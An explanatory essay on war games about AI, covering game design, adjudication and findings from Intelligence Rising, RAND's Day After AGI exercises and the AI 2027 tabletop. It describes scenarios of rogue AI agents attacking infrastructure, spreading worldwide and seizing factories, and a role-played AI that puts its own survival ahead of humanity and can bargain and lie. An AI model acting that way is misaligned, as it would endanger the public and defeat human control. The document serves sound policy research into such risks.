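# War games as a way to study how people respond to AI, where their judgement is biased, and what they predict

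## What is a war game, and why use one to study AI?

In a war game, people take on assigned roles and make decisions that change how a situation unfolds. War games began as training for army officers, but they need not involve war. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) lists natural disasters, economic cooperation and business strategy among their other subjects. Since 2017, researchers have also run war games about artificial intelligence. They have officials, company staff or students play presidents and chief executives, give them an AI crisis or an AI race to deal with, and record what the players do. The researchers hope to learn how people in power might respond to events that have not happened yet, where their judgement might go wrong, and what might follow.

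Definitions of a war game vary. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, the political scientists Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) define it as having human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from the players' decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution in an interview that she keeps to this definition when she designs games but loosens it when she collects old ones, because people have used the name for board games, video games and round-table discussions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a war game by a loop in which the players' decisions affect events, and events affect the players' next decisions. Without this loop, an exercise is a briefing or a seminar. It also matters that the players are human. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games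 played only by language models (AI systems trained on text) do not belong to the same method, disagreeing with commentators who expect AI to automate it.

In an invented example, six people take the **roles** of prime minister, energy minister, interior minister, defence minister, head of the intelligence service and head of an AI company. Each gets a page of background describing the **scenario**, or starting situation. The year is 2029, a third of the country lost power overnight, and engineers have traced the attack to one of the company's AI agents. The **facilitator**, who runs the game and narrates what happens, gives the cabinet half an hour to decide what to do. Ten minutes in, she tells the interior minister in a note that a neighbouring country has found the same agent in its own grid. New information introduced during play is called an **inject**.

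The cabinet orders the company to shut down every copy of the agent. Deciding whether the order works is called **adjudication**. The facilitator can use her own judgement, follow a written rule, roll a die or mix the three. In bigger games, a **control team**, or "white cell", adjudicates. Suppose the facilitator rolls a die and the order fails because some copies are running on machines outside the company's control. The ministers must then decide what to do next. Play stops after three rounds, which completes one **run**. In the **debrief** that follows, the players explain what they thought was going on and why they chose as they did. A short, discussion-based game like this one, lasting from two hours to a day, is a **tabletop exercise**. Full-scale war games can fill more than a week and take a year or longer to plan (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024, *Strategic Insights from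 Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*).

### Games that teach and games that answer a question

The same game with the same cabinet could be used to teach ministers or to study them. If the organiser wants ministers to get into the habit of asking who can physically switch a system off, she should include an inject that forces the question, and it does no harm if every group learns the same lesson. If she wants to know whether ministers would think of the question unprompted, that inject would make the game useless for that purpose. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, similarly notes that a designer who wants players to leave more worried about nuclear escalation may build a very different game from a scholar who wants to find out whether cyber attacks cause it.

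The UK Ministry of Defence says that a game built for either teaching or research usually has some benefit for the other. But it also repeats a 1966 warning from Francis McHugh, who wrote a US Naval War College manual, that designers do better to choose one purpose. The warning is directly relevant to AI games such as Intelligence Rising, a long-running game about an AI race. Its designers describe it as mainly a teaching game, but they have also drawn research findings from it.

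There are two kinds of research game. People play an **exploratory game** once or a few times to find out what issues and options come up. A single run might show our cabinet that nobody at the table knows who has the legal power to order a shutdown. An **analytic game** tests a hypothesis, which requires many runs under controlled conditions. The organiser might recruit forty groups, tell a random half that the agent came from a domestic company and the other half that it came from a foreign one, hold everything else fixed, and count how many groups in each half retaliate. The feature she varies is called the **treatment**.

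Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, complain that people often mistake exploratory games for analytic ones. They say a one-off game shows a possible future, not necessarily the likeliest one. With only one run and nothing to compare it with, nobody can tell whether the agent's foreign origin caused the retaliation or the defence minister happened to be hot-tempered. Replaying the game with key variables changed makes comparison possible. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a crisis game for this purpose at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. But Schneider says most games at the US Department of Defense still happen once, or once a year.

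Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), who work at the US Naval War College, object to this remedy in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*. They think that seeking quantitative rigour in a war game misunderstands the method, whose value lies in how people argue and adapt. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Running the grid game forty times would measure how those players behave in that scenario, but it would not forecast the next blackout.

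Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at RAND, sorts policy games by the kind of answer they give, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise her four types. In a *system exploration* game, experts lay out their mental models of a problem and how it may develop. They might trace which offices the first warning of a rogue AI agent would have to pass through, and where it would get stuck. An *alternative conditions* game compares decisions under different circumstances, such as whether the cabinet would share its evidence with a rival government more readily if the two had already signed an AI treaty. In an *innovation* game, players look for options outside present practice, such as a way for two states that distrust each other to prove that they have both paused the training of a new model. In an *evaluation* game, the organisers judge the players against a standard, for example whether regulators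 follow the national emergency plan for AI incidents within the hour it allows.

Bartels also cautions, in an article on military education, that an innovative idea from one afternoon of play is untested. The US Naval War College worked out its tactics between the world wars through decades of games, with a standing staff who varied the scenario, roles and rules and did research between runs.

### Response, bias and prediction

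Suppose the ministers order every AI data centre in the country offline within twenty minutes. A researcher can study that decision for three separate reasons.

The researcher can record the players' **response**, meaning what they decide or say when faced with an AI event. She can also look for **bias** in that response. The ministers may have fixed on the first explanation they heard. Or they may have acted because a game invites people to make moves, where a real cabinet would have waited for better information. This tendency is called **action bias**, and here it comes more from the game than from the players. Or she can study **prediction**, which can mean two different things. Players can state their own forecasts, such as the probability that an attack like this will happen by 2035. Or the researcher can treat the outcome of play as the forecast, on the theory that people playing the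 parties to a conflict will reach roughly the same outcome as the real parties would. Forecasters call this second method **simulated interaction**.

Researchers disagree about whether war games should predict anything. Compton and his co-authors say flatly that war games are not predictive models, and the Hoover Institution holds that they explain how and why an outcome came about but do not predict it. Tecott finds this position hard to defend. She argues that if a game reveals what causes people to behave in a certain way, it should help us estimate, at least probabilistically, how they will behave. She seems right about well-designed games that are run many times. She also acknowledges that her argument does not justify predictions from a single run.

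"Human reactivity" also has two senses in this field. One is simply how people respond, as above. The other comes from psychology, where **measurement reactivity** means a change in people caused by measuring or observing them. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, a paper on medical trials, notes that asking people about a behaviour changes it slightly and that people who wear a pedometer walk more. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* adds the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because a researcher is paying attention to them, and the observer-expectancy effect, in which experimenters subtly convey what they expect and participants act accordingly. All of these effects can occur in a war game. The facilitator may have written the scenario herself, and she narrates it for hours to people who can see her taking notes. Playing the game may also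 change participants' beliefs.

### What other methods offer

A researcher interested in the grid attack could run a cheaper **survey** instead, asking two thousand people whether they would shut the data centres down. No war game will match that sample size, and she can detect small effects if she varies the wording at random. But Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors claim that games have four advantages over surveys: players are more immersed, they resemble real decision-makers more closely than typical survey samples do, they interact, and they face the consequences of their choices. Tecott, who admires their article, points out that a game in a conference room can be more lifelike than a survey without being lifelike enough to show how people would act when millions of lives depend on the decision.

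A **game-theory model** needs no players. The modeller writes down who the actors are, what each can do and how much each values every outcome, then works out what each would choose. Suppose two governments both value a joint pause in AI development at 3, a joint race at 2, racing while the other pauses at 4, and pausing while the other races at 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing. This reasoning is more transparent than a war game, and the modeller can change a number and solve the model again in seconds. But she must know the options and values beforehand. RAND's mathematicians tried in the 1950s to build a Cold War game on tables of such values and failed, because they could not turn human behaviour into usable entries. A war game has people make the choices instead, and the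 game designer Volko Ruhnke argues that people "tend to make good simulators of humans."

In a **written scenario**, one author or team decides what every actor does. This allows a long and coherent story, which can be useful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that scenario planning helped Royal Dutch Shell come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. But the author has no opponent to make moves she didn't think of, as the other team does in a war game.

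**Forecasting tournaments** have the opposite strength, because they show over time who forecasts well. Many people put probabilities on precisely worded events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. None of the other methods produces such a track record. Our researcher could learn from a tournament that good forecasters see a 3 per cent chance of an AI-caused national blackout by 2035, but not what the cabinet would say to each other on the night. She would also have to wait until 2035 to score the forecast.

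### The case for gaming events without precedent

Andrew Reddie, a war-gaming researcher at Berkeley, asked in slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, "How do you study a phenomenon that has yet to occur?" Nuclear strategists have faced this problem for decades, because there have been no nuclear wars between states to observe. Panda and Reddie call it the "0-n problem". AI research only partly has this problem, because researchers can study smaller AI incidents with ordinary methods. Tecott advises against using war games where real data are readily available. But there are few or no past cases of larger events, such as a government deciding whether to let a rival be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks.

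Such events also depend on how several parties react to one another. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) uses a test from the policy scholar Edward Parson, under which role-play suits a problem when the key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents, when nobody has a good list of the available choices, and when many complex organisations may have to work together. It adds two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that large changes are likely and that the decision-makers are in conflict. A race to build AGI meets all five conditions. But the test mostly identifies problems that are hard to study with other methods, and they may be hard to study with a war game too. Players have no experience of a technology that does not exist, so somebody has to make up how it behaves. Avin and his co-authors admit that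 in the early AI role-plays, the results of players' actions depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world.

The remaining argument for war games is that they can reveal how people reason. Panda and Reddie observe that professionals' beliefs and attitudes to risk may never come up in an interview. A game makes players act on these, and in the debrief they can explain their decisions. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of gaming at RAND in the 1950s, quotes W. P. Davison's recollections of the Cold War game that RAND's social scientists built. Players who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom, and had criticised Western leaders as timid, usually became just as cautious when they had to make the decisions themselves. An interviewer would have recorded the bold views they expressed outside the game. Davison also noticed that players judged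 real foreign policy differently after the game than before it, an example of measurement reactivity.

This evidence has limits, because someone who watched only one game could form a confident view of how nuclear crises go that another game would contradict. In the rival game that RAND's mathematicians built, play went nuclear several times. In one run, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, an invented Middle East, then occupied them both. The social scientists' game never went nuclear. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* credits the difference to realism, which made players take their decisions more seriously. That explanation may be right, but the games had both different rules and different players, so comparing them can't show which caused the difference.

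By then war gaming was more than a century old. Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote the rules of *Kriegsspiel* in the 1820s, and the chief of the Prussian general staff recommended it to the whole army. The US Naval War College began war gaming in 1887 and rehearsed a war with Japan so often that Admiral Nimitz later said only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise. Nuclear weapons then shifted the focus of war games from manoeuvre towards politics. The RAND social scientists' game spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department, and from 1962 to 1967 American officials played the Sigma games on Vietnam, in which a control team ruled on public opinion as well as on bombing. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried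 out a first role-play on AI strategy. Avin and colleagues report that over the next two years the game was played at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants, who mostly chose their own roles and could try anything they could think of in the time available.

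## How is a war game about AI built and run?

The free-form role-play of 2017 grew into Intelligence Rising, in which teams playing two states and two technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge centre where Avin works. Two other designs come up often in this field. RAND runs the "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players usually act as the principals of the US National Security Council, the president's senior security advisers, and deal with a single crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) sets out the format and describes four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. It has run the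 exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page, with players including researchers from AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

| | Intelligence Rising | Day After AGI | AI Futures exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Players | 4 to 12 | 10 to 16 | 8 to 14 |
| Roles | Leaders of two states and two companies | Usually US security principals | Governments, companies, other groups and the AI itself |
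| Time covered | 10 to 14 years, in two-year turns | One week in Robot Insurgency, in two turns | A few months in each half-hour round |
| Who decides results | Rules and dice for research, the facilitator for policy | Nobody: RAND writes both turns in advance | The facilitator |

### The question and the scenario

A designer first chooses what she wants to find out, and much of the game's design follows from that choice. RAND wanted to know which issues players would struggle to understand, what capabilities they would wish they had, and which emergency plans they would want to have been written already. RAND could learn this without knowing whether the players' response would have worked, so its game didn't need a method of deciding results. The designers of Intelligence Rising wanted to see how companies weigh risky basic research against products that earn money sooner, and what makes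 a team take a project secret. Those choices are only meaningful if teams have limited resources, rivals, and several turns in which to face the consequences.

A scenario also contains assumptions that players can't argue with. RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players that politics and technology otherwise look much as they do today, so officials can use what they already know. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack through driverless vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government can't tell who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. RAND withheld the attacker's identity at first so that it could observe whom players suspected and how much their plans depended on who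 was responsible.

The AI Futures exercise begins in April 2027 of the team's scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project says this is the last moment in its scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, and it expects governments to consider extreme moves soon afterwards. Starting there saves hours of play. But players cannot prevent the theft or decide against building the system, so a game that ends in a race shows only that the players did not stop a race that was already under way.

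Intelligence Rising has a similar bias towards drama, which Avin and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted large technological changes into a few political terms, partly because role-play works well for large, uncertain effects and partly to make the game more exciting. They also could not run a realistic role-play about the politics of 2050. Facilitators tell players about the sped-up timeline in every debrief, but by then players have already made all their decisions.

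### Roles and players

In the early free-form games, the facilitator sometimes met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to work out a role and find out which questions interested them. Players took on health ministries, weapons makers, advocacy groups and the United Nations, among others. The designers could try out many ideas about who might matter, but they found it hard to identify patterns because the cast changed each time. They then fixed eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executive and head of AI research at Alphabet and at Tencent. Each player got a sheet about the character and the organisation. Even so, Avin and his co-authors found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but fewer had any idea of what technology executives care about.

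The designer of a war game has to decide which groups the players will represent. *The Endgame*, another AI game, gave three players to OpenAI, three to the US government, three to "Capital" and three to "The Public". *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a post about planning a game for around 50 people, calls this misguided because it treats the public as if it acted in the same ways and at the same speed as a company. The criticism seems fair, but the problem has no obvious solution. If no one plays the public, public opinion will affect the game only when the facilitator remembers to include it.

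The AI is the hardest role to cast. In Robot Insurgency, nobody plays it. The rogue agents never communicate, and the players have to guess what they want. The AI Futures Project has a person play the AI, with goals drawn from a distribution that includes aligned goals (ones that match what people intend), misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing this part among about a dozen people. He rolled dice at the start to find out what his character valued. His AI was not evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

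A person playing the AI can bargain, lie and change plans when the others do something unexpected, which a written script cannot. With the random draw, the organisers also don't have to decide before each run whether the AI will be friendly, although they still choose the odds. The main weakness, as Adler points out, is that he is not a superintelligence, and a real one would presumably come up with better plans. He was also one person with a few minutes to think, standing in for what might be millions of copies with different instructions, so a win for the humans doesn't show that they could beat a real superintelligence.

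The designer then has to recruit players. RAND looked first for current and former officials whose offices worked on AI policy, then for people from agencies that AGI might affect, and then followed up recommendations. It wanted at least ten players from varied professional backgrounds for each run. The participant table in Smith and colleagues adds up to 50 players across the four runs of Robot Insurgency. Of these, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run came from government, compared with one of the 12 in the third. Analysts are easier to book and may know more about AI, but they have less experience of how senior officials behave in meetings when they are frightened. RAND asked players for "light roleplay", in which they represent their department's interests without being bound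 by them, and did not require anyone to imitate a particular official.

Players can care more about a game's subject than about their roles. In Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame*, adapted from the AI Futures exercise, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement spent three hours playing governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and journalists. The organisers assigned roles by expertise, and they caution that the game was only as good as the players' ability to model their characters' perspectives. An animal advocate may be well informed about how a meat company's board thinks but still sees the company as an opponent.

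### Length

Making a game longer lets the consequences of decisions accumulate but reduces how many times it can be run. Intelligence Rising covers 10 to 14 years in about four hours, in five to seven turns of two years each. A team playing the US government therefore has less than 50 minutes to settle two years of AI policy, even without an introduction and debrief. The AI Futures exercise covers only a few months in each half-hour round, but players also have to keep up with a fictional AI that becomes more capable every round.

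RAND kept its exercise to two hours and required no preparation so that it could run it with many kinds of people. Senior officials are also more likely to give up two hours than a whole day. Rich Girven, writing for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, counts 52 runs and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. The number of runs is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page. But the 52 runs were spread over nine scenarios, or about six runs each, so the sample for each scenario is much smaller than the total suggests. The exercise also has only two turns, which leaves hardly any time for a decision to go wrong.

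The script makes this limitation worse. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency hear the same news in the second turn whatever they recommend in the first, so observers can't learn what a shutdown order or a threat against China would have led to. By the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, the exercise is closer to a seminar than to a war game. But because every group reacts to the same two situations, observers can compare their discussions.

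### Moves and secrets

A turn of Intelligence Rising begins with negotiation, in which the teams make offers and threats. Each team then gets two free-form policy actions, which can be anything its leaders could plausibly order, such as a tax on AI companies, an export ban or a spying operation. It also divides its AI researchers, which the rules represent as units of "talent", among research projects and products. A **technology tree** shows which technologies a team must complete before starting others, and which products and powers each technology makes available. Other numbers track the teams' resources, and an early version included a score for "world chaos", which rose with global instability.

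Limiting each team to two policy actions makes it show its priorities. A government that uses one on sanctions and one on espionage has none left for a safety treaty, and observers can count such choices. Real governments do hundreds of things at once, though, so a team may neglect safety in the game only because it has no third action. The technology tree has a different drawback. As the options multiplied, some players felt overwhelmed and picked at random or took the first project that looked good enough. Avin and his co-authors suspect that real decision-makers might face the same problem if AI speeds up AI research. They may be right, but a crowded game sheet would produce the same behaviour even if they were wrong.

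Teams can act openly or in secret, and the facilitator resolves everyone's moves together. Suppose the United States and China both announce a halt to work on a dangerous system, but China secretly keeps half its talent on the project. The American team has to choose its own research without knowing this. When the turn ends, the facilitator tells everybody what has become public and tells each team privately about its own results. The American players may see only a suspicious lack of new Chinese products. Secret moves let a researcher compare what teams promised with what they did, which a round-table discussion would not reveal. They also require the facilitator to keep track of both what has happened and what each team knows.

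The Day After exercises have little room for such deception. All the players are on the same side and sit in one meeting, which the facilitator chairs as the National Security Advisor. They discuss courses of action that, in the scenario, their staff have already prepared. This gets the group to a recommendation quickly and produces a single conversation to record. But no one plays China, so the exercise doesn't test the players' beliefs about how Beijing would respond.

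Later versions of Intelligence Rising moved partly online. CSER reports that the designers added a way to take part remotely, gave players victory conditions, and simplified both technology development and the handling of unusual actions. They wanted the game to serve its main purposes better and be easier to evaluate. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* also favours victory conditions over letting the simulation run, because they make a game more satisfying. But they complicate research. If the rules reward a team for reaching AGI first, researchers can't treat its eagerness to do so as a finding about the players.

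### Who decides what happens

The UK handbook calls adjudication free when it rests on the facilitator's judgement, rigid when it follows fixed rules and semi-rigid when it combines the two. It also describes consensual or minimal adjudication, in which the players mostly agree among themselves what happens. The handbook warns that role-play pulls a game towards free or consensual adjudication, and that restricting how the players interact can counter this but reduces the benefits of role-play. Major Tom Mouat's *Wargaming lecture* (2025) describes the same trade-off from the perspective of the British Defence Academy's wargaming school, using a scale of games that runs from creativity and original thought to analytical precision.

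Intelligence Rising is semi-rigid. For research, the players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project. Suppose a project succeeds if any die shows a six. The chance of success is then 17 per cent with one unit of talent, 42 per cent with three and 67 per cent with six, so doubling the talent from three units to six makes success only about 1.6 times as likely. A designer who picks that rule makes an assumption about how much extra researchers speed up AI progress, and the players experience that assumption as a fact about the world. Still, everyone can see the rule, and it is the same in every run. CSER says that writing down more of the rules made games more consistent and reduced the expertise a facilitator needs.

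Rules cannot anticipate every policy action. One way to handle actions they don't cover is a **matrix game**, in which players argue for what should happen and roll dice to decide. In a common form that *History of Wargaming Project* describes, a player states an action, its result and three reasons why it would succeed. Other players can make counter-arguments, and a referee decides what total the player must roll. In the simplest version, the action happens if the player rolls 7 or more on two dice; otherwise it fails and cannot happen later in the game.

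An action with no adjustment succeeds if two dice total 7 or more, which has a 58 per cent chance (21 of the 36 possible rolls). If the facilitator adds one point for a good argument, a roll of 6 is also enough, and the chance rises to 72 per cent (26 of 36). If she takes one point off, the player must roll at least 8, and the chance falls to 42 per cent (15 of 36).

In the invented cabinet whose power grid an AI agent has attacked, the interior minister's action is to order every data centre in the country to shut the agent down, and her intended result is that no copy is running there by midnight. She gives three reasons: the company has a list of its customers, emergency law allows the order, and data-centre owners don't want to be blamed for another blackout. The company's chief executive objects that some customers have copied the agent onto their own machines. The energy minister adds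 that few data centres can reach their engineers at night.

Suppose the facilitator adds a point for each reason she finds strong and subtracts one for each strong objection. She accepts the customer list and the emergency law as reasons but thinks the owners' fear of blame is speculative. Of the objections, she accepts only the one about copied agents, so the minister gains one point. The minister rolls a 4 and a 2, and the extra point raises her total from 6 to 7. By midnight the agent is gone from the country.

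Another facilitator, hearing the same arguments, might think that only the customer list will make much difference and that both objections are strong, which subtracts one point from the roll. The 6 becomes 5, the agent keeps running, and the cabinet spends the next turn considering whether to cut the power to its own cities. Both facilitators have followed the rules, but they would disagree about the outcome on any roll of 6 or 7, or 11 of the 36 combinations (31 per cent).

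The gap between generous and strict facilitators widens when a plan needs several successes. Suppose the cabinet must shut down the agent, then restore the grid, then persuade its neighbour to share evidence. A generous facilitator who gives each step a 72 per cent chance gives the whole plan a 37 per cent chance. A strict one who gives each step a 42 per cent chance gives the whole plan 7 per cent. Over three turns, a facilitator's mild optimism about governments can make a good ending five times as likely, and players may mistake that result for evidence about governments.

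Dice restrain the facilitator a little. She can make an action unlikely without ruling it out, and the players can see that she didn't choose the result. But dice also add luck. A sound plan with a 72 per cent chance of success still fails more than one time in four, and a group that plays only once won't see the other outcome. Some designers leave dice out. Mouat's *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020) includes a method of diceless adjudication, and his slides for *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (2025) cover successful games without chance. A diceless game avoids bad luck, but its results depend entirely on how strong somebody judges the arguments to be.

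Free adjudication relies on the facilitator even more, because she doesn't have to state any odds. In the early free-form role-plays she sometimes used a random number generator, but in at least one game she also decided how fast technology advanced. Inventive players make her job harder, because they may propose a scheme nobody has considered, and she has a few minutes to decide how the Chinese government, the stock market and an imaginary AI would react.

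### Records and the debrief

At a Day After exercise, a dedicated notetaker records the issues players discuss, the capabilities and plans they ask for, and the needs their discussion only implies. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs. This method captures worries that no one stated as a request, but it depends on an analyst's reading of what the players meant. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. These changes are sensible in an exploratory game, but they make differences between groups harder to interpret.

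RAND's facilitator ends by asking players to look back at their first responses now that they know who was responsible. Some groups also **backcast**, working backwards from the crisis to find what could have prevented or softened it. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator reveals the secret moves during the debrief. Players then assess how well they served their character's goals, describe what surprised them and dispute the facilitator's rulings. Avin and his co-authors consider this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. The organisers also survey players before and after the game, and collect observations made during play.

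Players in at least some AI Futures exercises follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. Officials can therefore speak more freely, but outside readers can't tell whether the person who proposed bombing a data centre was a general or a graduate student.

Outsiders also need the rules to repeat a game. The AI Futures team announced in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* that it planned an online version with language models in the other roles. One would-be developer replied that the public summary contained very little about how the exercise worked. Sentient Futures shared the materials for its adaptation so others could run it. *Rehearsing the Future*, which presents a single-player alternative, notes that exercises usually happen in person, take hours and are hard to organise, so few outsiders will repeat one if they first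 have to guess the rules.

A useful record of the cabinet's shutdown order would fit on one line and include the action, the reasons and objections that the facilitator accepted, the one-point bonus, the roll of 6 and the success. A reader who thought the facilitator too generous could then see that the order would have failed without the bonus. If the only note is that the government shut down the agent, readers can't separate the minister's decision from the facilitator's opinion and the dice.

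## How do players respond to a sudden AI crisis?

RAND's *Infinite Potential* series of reports covers its Day After exercises. The notes from these games show only what players recommended and how they argued for it, because nobody decides whether a plan works.

| Subject of report | Games | Dates | What players faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Published October 2025 | China starts a crash programme to build AGI, then a US company says it has AGI |
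| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | A deadly cyberattack turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | A Chinese AI shuts US spies out of Chinese networks, and cyberattacks follow |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Published April 2026 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure |
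| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Five different scenarios |
| Economic and social disruption | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Two scenarios about AI's effects on jobs, business and society |
| European games | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Various crises, set or played in Europe |

The games in the table add up to 102, but the total is probably lower because the reports overlap. RAND's loss-of-control report covers Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, Remote Control, European Energy and a scenario about energy on the Korean peninsula. Cyber Surprise also has its own report, and Business and Civil Society is also in the report on economic disruption. RAND's European report may include games of European Energy. Even 102 is far fewer than the hundreds of games RAND has run, so the published findings come from only part of the programme.

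Players given the same briefing often wanted opposite things. Much of their disagreement came from how they defined AGI, whether they thought building it first would bring a lasting advantage, and whom they blamed for an attack. Players also became bolder when they thought they were about to lose an option.

### What AGI is, and whether being first matters

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario with no attack. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies have learned that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion on an effort to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company tells the government that it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct support.

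Players could not check either claim. The twelve-month figure might be a serious estimate or a slogan, and a company that wants government support has a reason to exaggerate. Players therefore wanted the government to be able to judge the state of advanced AI for itself, at home and abroad. Girven lists credible technical verification first among the themes that came up across the six runs. Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation, and looked for ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

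How urgent the crisis seemed to players depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues explain that some definitions require an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, while others stress how quickly it could become far more capable than people. For example, a treasury secretary with the human-level definition in mind might expect the company's system to do a great deal of office work cheaply, and China to have something similar a year later. She would think there is time for hearings and a bill in Congress. A defence secretary who expects AGI to design its own successors within months would think the decision has to be made this week, because a country that is a year behind may never catch up.

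Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations in the games depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Some players believed that whoever got AGI first would gain a lead, known as a first-mover advantage. They called for a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously players considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely or harder to control.

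Some players made different recommendations because they feared the technology itself. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. But a player who thinks that AGI brings a lasting lead, and that nobody yet knows how to control it, could reasonably worry both about falling behind and about building it first.

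Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI brings a durable advantage. This may be the hardest of their requests to meet. Tests could show what the company's system can do, but not how long its lead will last, because that depends on factors such as how fast China can copy it.

These findings link beliefs to recommendations, but they don't show that the beliefs came first. An official who already wanted to confront China might accept the idea of a first-mover advantage because it supports doing so. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that experts expect rivals to catch up within six months, and the other half that experts expect a permanent lead. If the two halves then made different recommendations, the belief would have caused at least part of the difference.

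### Who is behind the attack

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players don't yet know who launched the cyberattack. All four groups discussed the likely culprit, and Smith and colleagues found that players' preferred responses differed widely depending on whom they suspected. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act first to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

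These plans conflict because the United States can't easily mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation on network security. A wrong guess in the first few days could therefore alienate China, whose help matters most.

Some players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses, but that label seems too strong. Players admitted that they didn't know how much economic and social damage their emergency measures would do, and they could regret isolating a data centre that turned out not to be compromised.

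Players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were themselves disruptive.

When players learned in the second turn that rogue AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China. Players suggested setting up a back channel with Beijing before any such crisis. All four groups also wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also asked for a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI.

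Every group's plan also required large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Players in only one of the four runs pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need for this. The point is obvious once somebody makes it, but a researcher who had seen only one run would probably have missed it, which is a good argument for running an exploratory game several times.

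Two of the groups discussed what to ask of the public, and players disagreed. Some wanted civilians to help as they might in wartime civil defence, perhaps by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. In all four runs, at least some players argued that only AI-enabled defences could cope with such attacks in future, so they wanted a plan to keep AI research going, which would be difficult while disconnecting data centres.

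The script had just cleared China of blame, which makes the players' consensus on working with China less impressive. Real officials might never receive such definite news. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers a scenario with more confusing evidence. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's advisers in seven games. They faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited grievances about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart quickly enough to respond. They also concluded that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate.

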